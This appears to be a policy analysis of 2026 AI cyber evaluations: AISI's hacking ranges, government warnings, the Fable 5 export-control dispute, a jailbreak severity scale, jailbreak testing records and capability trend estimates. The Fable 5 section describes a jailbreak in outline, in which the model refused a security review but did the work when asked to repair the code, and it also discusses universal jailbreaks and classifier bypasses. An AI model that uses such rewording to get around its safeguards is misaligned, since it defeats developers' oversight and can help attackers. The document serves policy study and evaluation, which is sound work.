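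Completions of The Last Ones rose from 3 to 6 in a month, but the data don't establish that the newer version was better at this range. If the two versions were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Cooling Tower adds some evidence that the newer version was better. If the April version also had ten attempts at that range, the chance of so large a difference across the two ranges, under the same assumption, is about 7%. The newer version was probably better, but 20 runs on each range are too few to usefully estimate by how much.

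Comparisons between rival models are even weaker and cannot support a ranking. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but scored slightly higher on expert capture-the-flag tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. The report on the May retest listed 3 completions for GPT-5.5 instead of 2. Mythos Preview's expert score was 73% in AISI's April evaluation, so its two reported scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models.

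The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6. If individual runs typically landed about six steps from their model's average, the margin of error on that lead would be a little over five steps either way, and the lead would probably be real. If the runs varied much more, the lead might be due to chance. AISI's chart shows the range of results, but officials who read only the headline average wouldn't know which was the case.

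The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck. If the models were equally able, the chance that all three failures in 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455, even if Sol made only three attempts. The cause of the difference is less certain. AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the test shows only that the Astra models did better under these conditions.

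Sol's failure is also the best evidence that Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones. In July Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. April's 3 out of 10 and December's 12 out of 12 came from different models on different networks, so comparing them requires a model that took both tests, as Sol did. AISI hasn't tested Anthropic's models on Zero Energy, so the results can't show that OpenAI has overtaken Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, which doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable, though it was much faster and cheaper.

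These intervals account only for chance differences between runs on the same network. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed there again, but an official who wants to know what share of well-defended companies the model could break into has a sample of only one network. AISI would learn more about that share from one attempt on each of twelve different networks than from another twelve on Zero Energy, although at five months per network that would be slow and expensive.

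The uncertainty about the success rate hardly matters for some decisions, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. At a true success rate of 30%, someone making ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At 11%, the bottom of the interval for April, the chance is still about 69%. Officials could therefore decide whether to warn weakly defended companies without knowing whether the rate was 30% or 60%. They still needed to know whether the target had defenders, because each failed attempt on a guarded network is another chance to catch the intruder.

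### What governments told organisations

#### The April warning to American banks

In the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of large US banks about the risks from such models. AISI had not yet published its evaluation, so the public evidence for the warning came from Anthropic.

Other agencies also depended on Anthropic's account. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, used the words "Anthropic says" to introduce Mythos Preview's most alarming ability, which was finding previously unknown flaws in software and turning them into working exploits. Attributing the claim was good practice because it showed readers who was vouching for it.

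Anthropic's claim was about finding new flaws in widely used software. AISI's evaluation didn't settle that claim when the evaluation appeared, because it mostly tested something else. The Last Ones tested whether a model could work its way through a weak network. A large bank is also the kind of target AISI said it could draw no conclusion about.

The warning was still reasonable. Banks run the same widely used software as everyone else, so new flaws in it would affect them however good their security teams were. Software companies could also check the particular flaws Anthropic reported, which made its claim easier to verify than most claims companies make about their own products. A private warning does little harm if it is premature. Anthropic's claim would have been too weak a basis for stronger action, such as new rules on which AI products banks could use.

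#### The ministers' letter and the Five Eyes statement

British ministers also drew on AISI's testing when they wrote to business leaders in April, after AISI had published its results. Many ordinary companies have small, weakly defended networks, so the letter's audience was closer to what AISI had measured. In the evaluation, AISI advised getting the basics right by installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs. That advice didn't depend on how the model would perform against strong defences.

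In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

No single test could establish that forecast. The agencies could have pointed to recent progress in AISI's tests. No model could finish an expert-level task before April 2025, and one finished a 32-step attack in April 2026. Forecasters have also estimated how fast AI hacking ability doubles, and one estimate later reached Parliament. But the statement opens with what the agencies expect, and a company director can't easily tell whether "months" comes from test results, secret intelligence or the developers' plans. A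 sentence on the evidence would have made the warning more persuasive and easier to check afterwards.

It was about right for simulated networks. Five months later, models were getting through a simulated network that experts had tried to secure.

#### The NCSC's December advice

Of the four cases, the NCSC's December advice is the clearest example of officials acting on a government test. The NCSC had helped to review the range, and it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI published the results. The advice called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and recommended that organisations expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

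The NCSC also considered risk assessments from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The test supports this view. A company might have assumed that only a few skilled groups could find a new route through a carefully designed network, and that they would save the effort for valuable targets. If a model can find one for $168, the company needs to reconsider that assumption, even if safeguards and security teams would stop most such attempts today.

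The other advice is sound but has less to do with Zero Energy. Because of the router mistake, the models didn't have to break in through the company's outward-facing machines, so the test is little evidence of whether exposing less to the internet helps. Fast updates help mainly against flaws that software makers have already fixed, but the Astra models worked out new methods. The lesson specific to Zero Energy is that organisations should assume an intruder may get inside and make sure that somebody would notice. AISI's results can't show how well such monitoring would work, but it was the main defence missing from the test.

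### Four headlines

Headlines about Zero Energy were mostly accurate but tended to feature the most dramatic number. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) both led with the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, used the words "blew through" to describe the models beating the range the first time AISI used it, not how long they took.

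Constantin's article covered the router mistake and explained that the safeguards were off. Readers who saw only the headline would probably have assumed that the model was the one on sale. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 objected that this compares making a test with passing it. A fair comparison would have skilled people attack the same network under the same conditions.

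Kovacs's (2026) headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, focused on the test instead of the model's speed. This is closer to what AISI considered most significant, that a range it had expected to last was already too easy for the best models. Zorz's headline gave security managers a reason to care by calling the range "hardened" and connecting the result to the NCSC's advice, but it didn't mention that nobody was defending the network.

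If a headline has room for only one condition, the lack of a security team is probably the best choice. Attackers may eventually get similar models without safeguards, but they will still face a security team at well-defended companies.

### Were the warnings overstated or late?

AISI's own caveats support most of the case that the warnings were overstated. In eight months of tests, no model faced a security team that was trying to stop it. The April range was weak by design, and the December one gave the models a head start. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests of breaking in, but scored almost the same on its tests of evading detection (52% against 51%). If models are getting better at intrusion much faster than at staying hidden, companies that monitor their networks may be in less danger than the ranges suggest. In November, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber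 threat* (2026) took a fairly restrained view, judging that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale.

This is a good argument against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can break into any company, but a weaker one against the warnings, which mostly asked organisations to do things they should have done anyway. Many organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight, so the test's lack of a security team was realistic for them. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face's real systems in July, so the evidence of danger no longer came only from simulations.

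The dates give some support to the opposite complaint, that the warnings came too late. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and the NCSC published its advice 18 days later, two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. AISI needed time to check and write up its findings, and officials may have briefed important organisations privately. But a short notice in mid-November, without technical details, would have given everyone else two more weeks to prepare.

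The two weeks matter much less than the years of neglect before them. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses that AI could find. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported on a survey in which MPs warned that Britain was unprepared for future threats. A House of Lords committee had already criticised the government's preparations. fromIT observed that none of the NCSC's December advice was new, and that the NCSC just wanted organisations to follow it faster. Organisations that had acted on the April advice would have had eight months to prepare, so most of the delay was in responding to the warnings.

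The warnings also look better timed given how quickly freely downloadable models catch up. AISI estimated in July that these models lag by four to seven months. If that holds for a jump this large, which is far from certain, one with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities and removable safeguards could be available between about March and June 2027. An organisation that starts reassessing its defences in December would have a few months to improve them before then.

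## The jailbreak report that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, June 2026

In June 2026, the US government acted on a finding about a model's safeguards, whereas AISI had run its cyber ranges with safeguards switched off. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Within a day of hearing about it, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic shut it down worldwide, and it stayed offline for 18 days.

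### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, had completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in April.

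The government knew the launch was coming. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said Anthropic had told officials about the release several times and nobody had objected.

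The dates below come mainly from Axios and from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Times are Washington time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon phones senior officials about its report; at least five other companies also call by the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
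| 12 June, about 5.20 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States, as Kahn explained in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. This was close to the complete withdrawal officials had asked for that afternoon.

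The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named a 2018 export-control law as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers in China, but a ban on every foreign national was unprecedented.

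### What Amazon found

Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. The researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts by hand.

This account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shown her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had also tested Mythos and Opus, a less capable line of Anthropic models. The tests used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws the researchers had planted.

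Mythos had become famous for finding flaws nobody knew about and combining several of them into an attack, and neither kind of code is a good test of that ability. A model may have read about a publicly known flaw during training. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be much easier to find than one that experts have overlooked for years.

In a single, more serious case, Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic included this in its account of 30 June, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the night of the shutdown, mentioned only the discovery of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Moussouris mentioned only scripts that tested the repairs. She may have meant the same code, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original flaw. She believed she was the only outside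 expert who had read the paper, so most people in the public argument relied on her summary or Anthropic's.

### Three accounts of the same report

#### The officials

Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos, so only its safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities from the general public. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could get past those safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Fox Business reported the much stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

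Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its report was hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival. The company declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been unreachable at a wellness retreat.

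By the officials' own account, the order was partly a response to the company's attitude, which a jailbreak report doesn't measure. There was also political friction, as the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Kahn relayed an unnamed source's remark that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", so consulting her may have made matters worse. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours more scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives.

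#### Anthropic

Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak that gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It argued that this did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

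#### Moussouris

Moussouris went further than Anthropic. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote on X, as Ma reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026). Defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thought the researchers had asked only for that. She had relevant experience and a long-standing position on such controls, having helped renegotiate an international export agreement whose wording had accidentally covered ordinary defensive work.

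About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris said her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper. Their letter was therefore useful evidence of what other models could do, but not of what Amazon had found.

#### The test on classified systems

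A separate report about Mythos became mixed up with the dispute. Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had described Mythos breaking into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist published the quotation, and Tom's Hardware later linked it to the ban.

The result came from an authorised internal test, not an outside attack, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The Economist's reporter, Shashank Joshi, warned against taking the words literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats. The officials who explained the order to Axios and Fox Business did not cite the test. Even if they had it in mind, it could not show whether Amazon's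 technique gave Fable 5's users the same abilities, because it concerned what Mythos could do for government experts.

### Questions that the dispute ran together

#### Whether the technique bypassed a safeguard

Fable 5 refused one request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded the request. This was a bypass only if the safeguards should have blocked the work. After the model came back online, Anthropic published a list of what its filters are meant to stop. Anthropic classifies repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign. It classifies finding flaws that other tools can find as "low-risk", and the filters block some of this work as a precaution. Anthropic aims to block the automatic generation of exploits.

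Going by that list, Moussouris was right about the repairs, but the safeguards apparently should have stopped the exploit demonstration. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the technique involved only routine defensive work, though a demonstration for one simple flaw is far from a usable attack.

#### What it released, and whether that was new

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic listed could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from 2025.

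This is the most important evidence in the case because it compares the jailbreak with what an attacker could already get. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its announcement didn't give the number of attempts or say how much help each model received. The company did name widely available models, so anyone with Amazon's paper could check the claim.

The retests show that the results in Amazon's paper were ordinary, but not what the technique would have produced on harder code. If it had worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, the officials' fears would have been justified, and comparing Haiku's performance on easy flaws would not have revealed this. A better test would use the technique on code with very difficult flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and the best rival models. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique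 to Mythos, but it gave no results from such a test. The officials offered no public evidence for their claim that the technique did expose such abilities.

#### Who could use it

Anyone with a Fable 5 account could have typed the request, but turning the answers into something useful took several manual steps, which a complete beginner might have struggled with. A competent attacker would have found it easier to use one of the other models, which needed no bypass. Anthropic was also keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse.

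Amazon's finding was hardly a reason to withdraw Mythos 5. The model's users were vetted organisations that already had access to a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was of little use to them. The government might have had other reasons to worry about foreigners using Mythos 5.

#### Whether the order would reduce the risk

If other models could do the same work, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could quickly switch to one of them. The order also divided users by nationality, which is a poor way to identify criminals, and Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries.

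The withdrawal hurt defenders more than attackers. Scientific American pointed to Mozilla, which had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox that it later fixed. The magazine also warned that sudden withdrawals could push companies outside the United States towards weaker tools or Chinese systems. Straight Arrow reported that the order also cut off access for Britain's AISI, one of the few organisations able to test whether the officials were right.

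On the public evidence, Amazon's finding justified asking for a repair and a quick investigation, but not 18 days of controls on two models. There is still a reasonable case for a short pause. On the Friday afternoon, officials had a warning from a credible company about a three-day-old model with a huge number of users, and they couldn't know how far the technique would go. A mistaken pause of a few days would have done limited harm. But Anthropic said publicly that night that other models could find the same flaws, and CAISI, the government's testing unit, is part of the department that issued the order. CAISI could have checked that claim first, and the result would have been a much better guide to whether the controls should continue.

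### What officials said and what they wrote down

Most of the important communication took place by phone. Amazon had a written paper, but it raised the alarm in calls, including one between its chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. The government also made its first demand to Anthropic by phone. Officials mentioned a national security threat but, according to the company's side, gave no details. The letter that followed imposed the controls without specifying the concern. Anthropic wrote that night that the government had so far given it "only verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

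Anthropic therefore had to guess at the basis for the order, and it responded to the report it believed was the reason. If officials had acted on something else, such as the calls from the five other companies, Anthropic's response did not address their actual reason.

Officials may have had good reasons to keep a working bypass out of public documents. They could still have sent Anthropic a confidential page listing the model version the researchers had tested, what it had produced, which other models they had tried and what the government wanted changed. Writing it would have taken an hour or two, and listing the other models would have shown officials whether they knew the most important fact, which was whether those models could produce the same output.

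### How the dispute ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and met with the government daily. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was reasonable to restore this version first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government was relying on the users rather than the safeguards.

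For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that one will get through. If each attempt had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 63%.

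When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own retests. So a user may lose Fable 5's answer and get a similar one from Opus. Passing requests to Opus makes sense if Amazon's technique never got anything out of Fable 5 that other models couldn't produce, but in that case the new classifier can't have reduced the danger by much.

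Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. After the model returned, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

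Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. These conditions had little to do with the jailbreak technique. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a common industry standard.

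These promises address the complaint that Anthropic had not taken officials seriously. They may also reflect the government's bargaining power. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed the sale. One person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request the same month. Formal rules on testing before release came later.

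A government that acts this way may also learn less in future. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss weaknesses with officials and might keep more models to themselves.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

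Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. The total sets a minimum level, which they can raise if the scoring seems to miss something, but can't lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and call the jailbreak CJS-0.

The public accounts of Amazon's report suggest roughly these scores:

| Criterion | What produces a high score | Fable 5 in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets far beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Zero if Anthropic's retests are right; very high if the officials' claim about full cyber abilities is right |
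| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Low to moderate: it found several flaws, but produced one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can mount an attack with little effort | Moderate: the request was simple, but the rest took manual work |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Very high, at least once newspapers had printed it |

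Anthropic and the officials might have roughly agreed on three of the four scores, which are matters of degree. Their dispute is entirely about the fourth, capability gain. The jailbreak rates CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, however easy it is to find, but would rate near the top of the scale on the officials' account. With a shared scale, everyone would have known which experiment to run, though the scale alone would not have settled the dispute.

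Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The comparison with existing tools is right for a decision about one product, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers have equally good alternatives. But it also makes a jailbreak count as less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. A government that judged each product this way could conclude that no single jailbreak mattered, even though attackers had many dangerous models to choose from. It would need to separately assess what all the available models allow people to do.

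A severity scale would be more credible if someone other than the developer could assign the score. Developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for repairs, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. Researchers may also break a company's usage rules just by looking for jailbreaks, so some may not feel safe reporting what they find. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

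Anthropic published the framework as an early draft and asked for criticism. As of December 2026, Anthropic and its partners do not appear to have published an agreed version.

### AISI's record of breaking safeguards

Britain's AISI has the best public record of how well safeguards resist attack. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than what Amazon found. By late 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

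The effort required to jailbreak a model has increased a great deal. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. When the UK government announced these results, it said that every system remained open to some kind of bypass, but that companies had made "huge strides".

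Progress has been uneven across areas. Biological misuse is among the best defended, and AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, even in the same model. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI concluded that the developer's effort mattered most.

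Attackers' methods have also improved. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security-policy newsletter, reported that the jailbreak produced forbidden hacking content.

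The order against Anthropic looks inconsistent with the treatment of GPT-5.5, since the US government imposed no comparable order on OpenAI. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. But GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests of hacking ability, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 may have been considerably better than Mythos Preview, which would partly explain the difference in treatment, but officials did not publish a comparison.

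AISI had also tested Fable 5. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's method worked only for some kinds of request, but a minister who read only the first would probably think the model less secure than one who read only the second.

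This kind of testing is most useful before launch, while the developer can still change the safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI did not test the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, before they launched.

### Why no model is jailbreak-proof

Every system AISI had tested by late 2025 would fail a rule that models must have no jailbreaks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and the reasons apply to every developer.

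Much of the difficulty is that a defender and an attacker can make the same request. Asking a model to repair a program can help the program's owner, but it can also show an attacker what is wrong with it. The safeguard can screen the request but usually can't verify who sent it or why. If developers make the safeguard stricter, it also blocks more legitimate work.

Suppose that 10 million coding requests include 1,000 from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 990 malicious requests, miss 10, and block about 200,000 innocent ones. Anthropic can miss fewer by widening what it calls the "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, but Fable 5's margin was already so wide that security professionals were joking about it on launch day.

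Nobody could verify perfect resistance either. Even a thousand failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, and they couldn't rule out a method that no tester had thought of.

Regulators could instead ask how much a jailbreak costs, what it gives access to and how quickly the developer would notice. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and breaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result doesn't show how much it would have cost to jailbreak the version that the government took offline.

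## A trend line presented to Parliament

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned what one model could do during one week in June 2026. In September, the British government gave Parliament evidence of how fast models were improving. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement by the minister for AI on 7 September, reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models "could reliably complete" had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that recent models had substantially exceeded that trend.

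The figure comes from AISI's May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which the minister rounded up. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The minister's sentence is accurate, but a member of Parliament couldn't have told from it what AISI had measured. The "length" of a task is the time a human expert would need, and "reliably" means four times in five. The tasks were self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness, which cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. The minister also gave no end date for the trend, so readers would probably have assumed it ran up to September, by which time the estimate was seven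 months old.

### From test scores to a time horizon

AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in March 2025 and keeps a well-known chart of the results.

The testers first pay skilled people to do each task and record how long they take, or estimate the time if nobody has done it. The model then attempts every task several times. Short tasks usually go better than long ones, so the testers fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. METR (2026) uses a logistic curve, which can be written as:

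p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a skilled person needs. The testers choose the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. The value h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. With a larger β, the chance of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

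Suppose the best fit for an invented model is h = 2 hours and β = 1:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 7.5 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete short tasks.

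Fitting one curve to all the tasks can also produce odd results. METR tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

### Five months or seven

If a horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months, so small differences in D soon produce large differences in the forecast.

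METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months.

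| Doubling time | Source | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, relayed by Faisal | 10 times | 102 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 5 months | Narayan, September 2026 | 5.3 times | 28 times |
| 7 months | METR, original trend | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 8 times |

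AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching a 40-hour working week from there takes about 7.2 doublings, which is three years at five months per doubling and almost five years at eight. AISI made those two estimates of the doubling time three months apart, and a minister could reach opposite conclusions from them about whether to act in this Parliament or leave the problem to the next.

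The doubling time also depends on where the line starts. In January 2026 METR calculated it as 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Those figures imply growth of about 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times a year, so someone could make growth look slower or faster by choosing a different first year. AISI started in late 2024 because that was when developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its estimate also didn't depend much on any one model, ranging only from 4.1 to 5.0 months when each was left out in turn.

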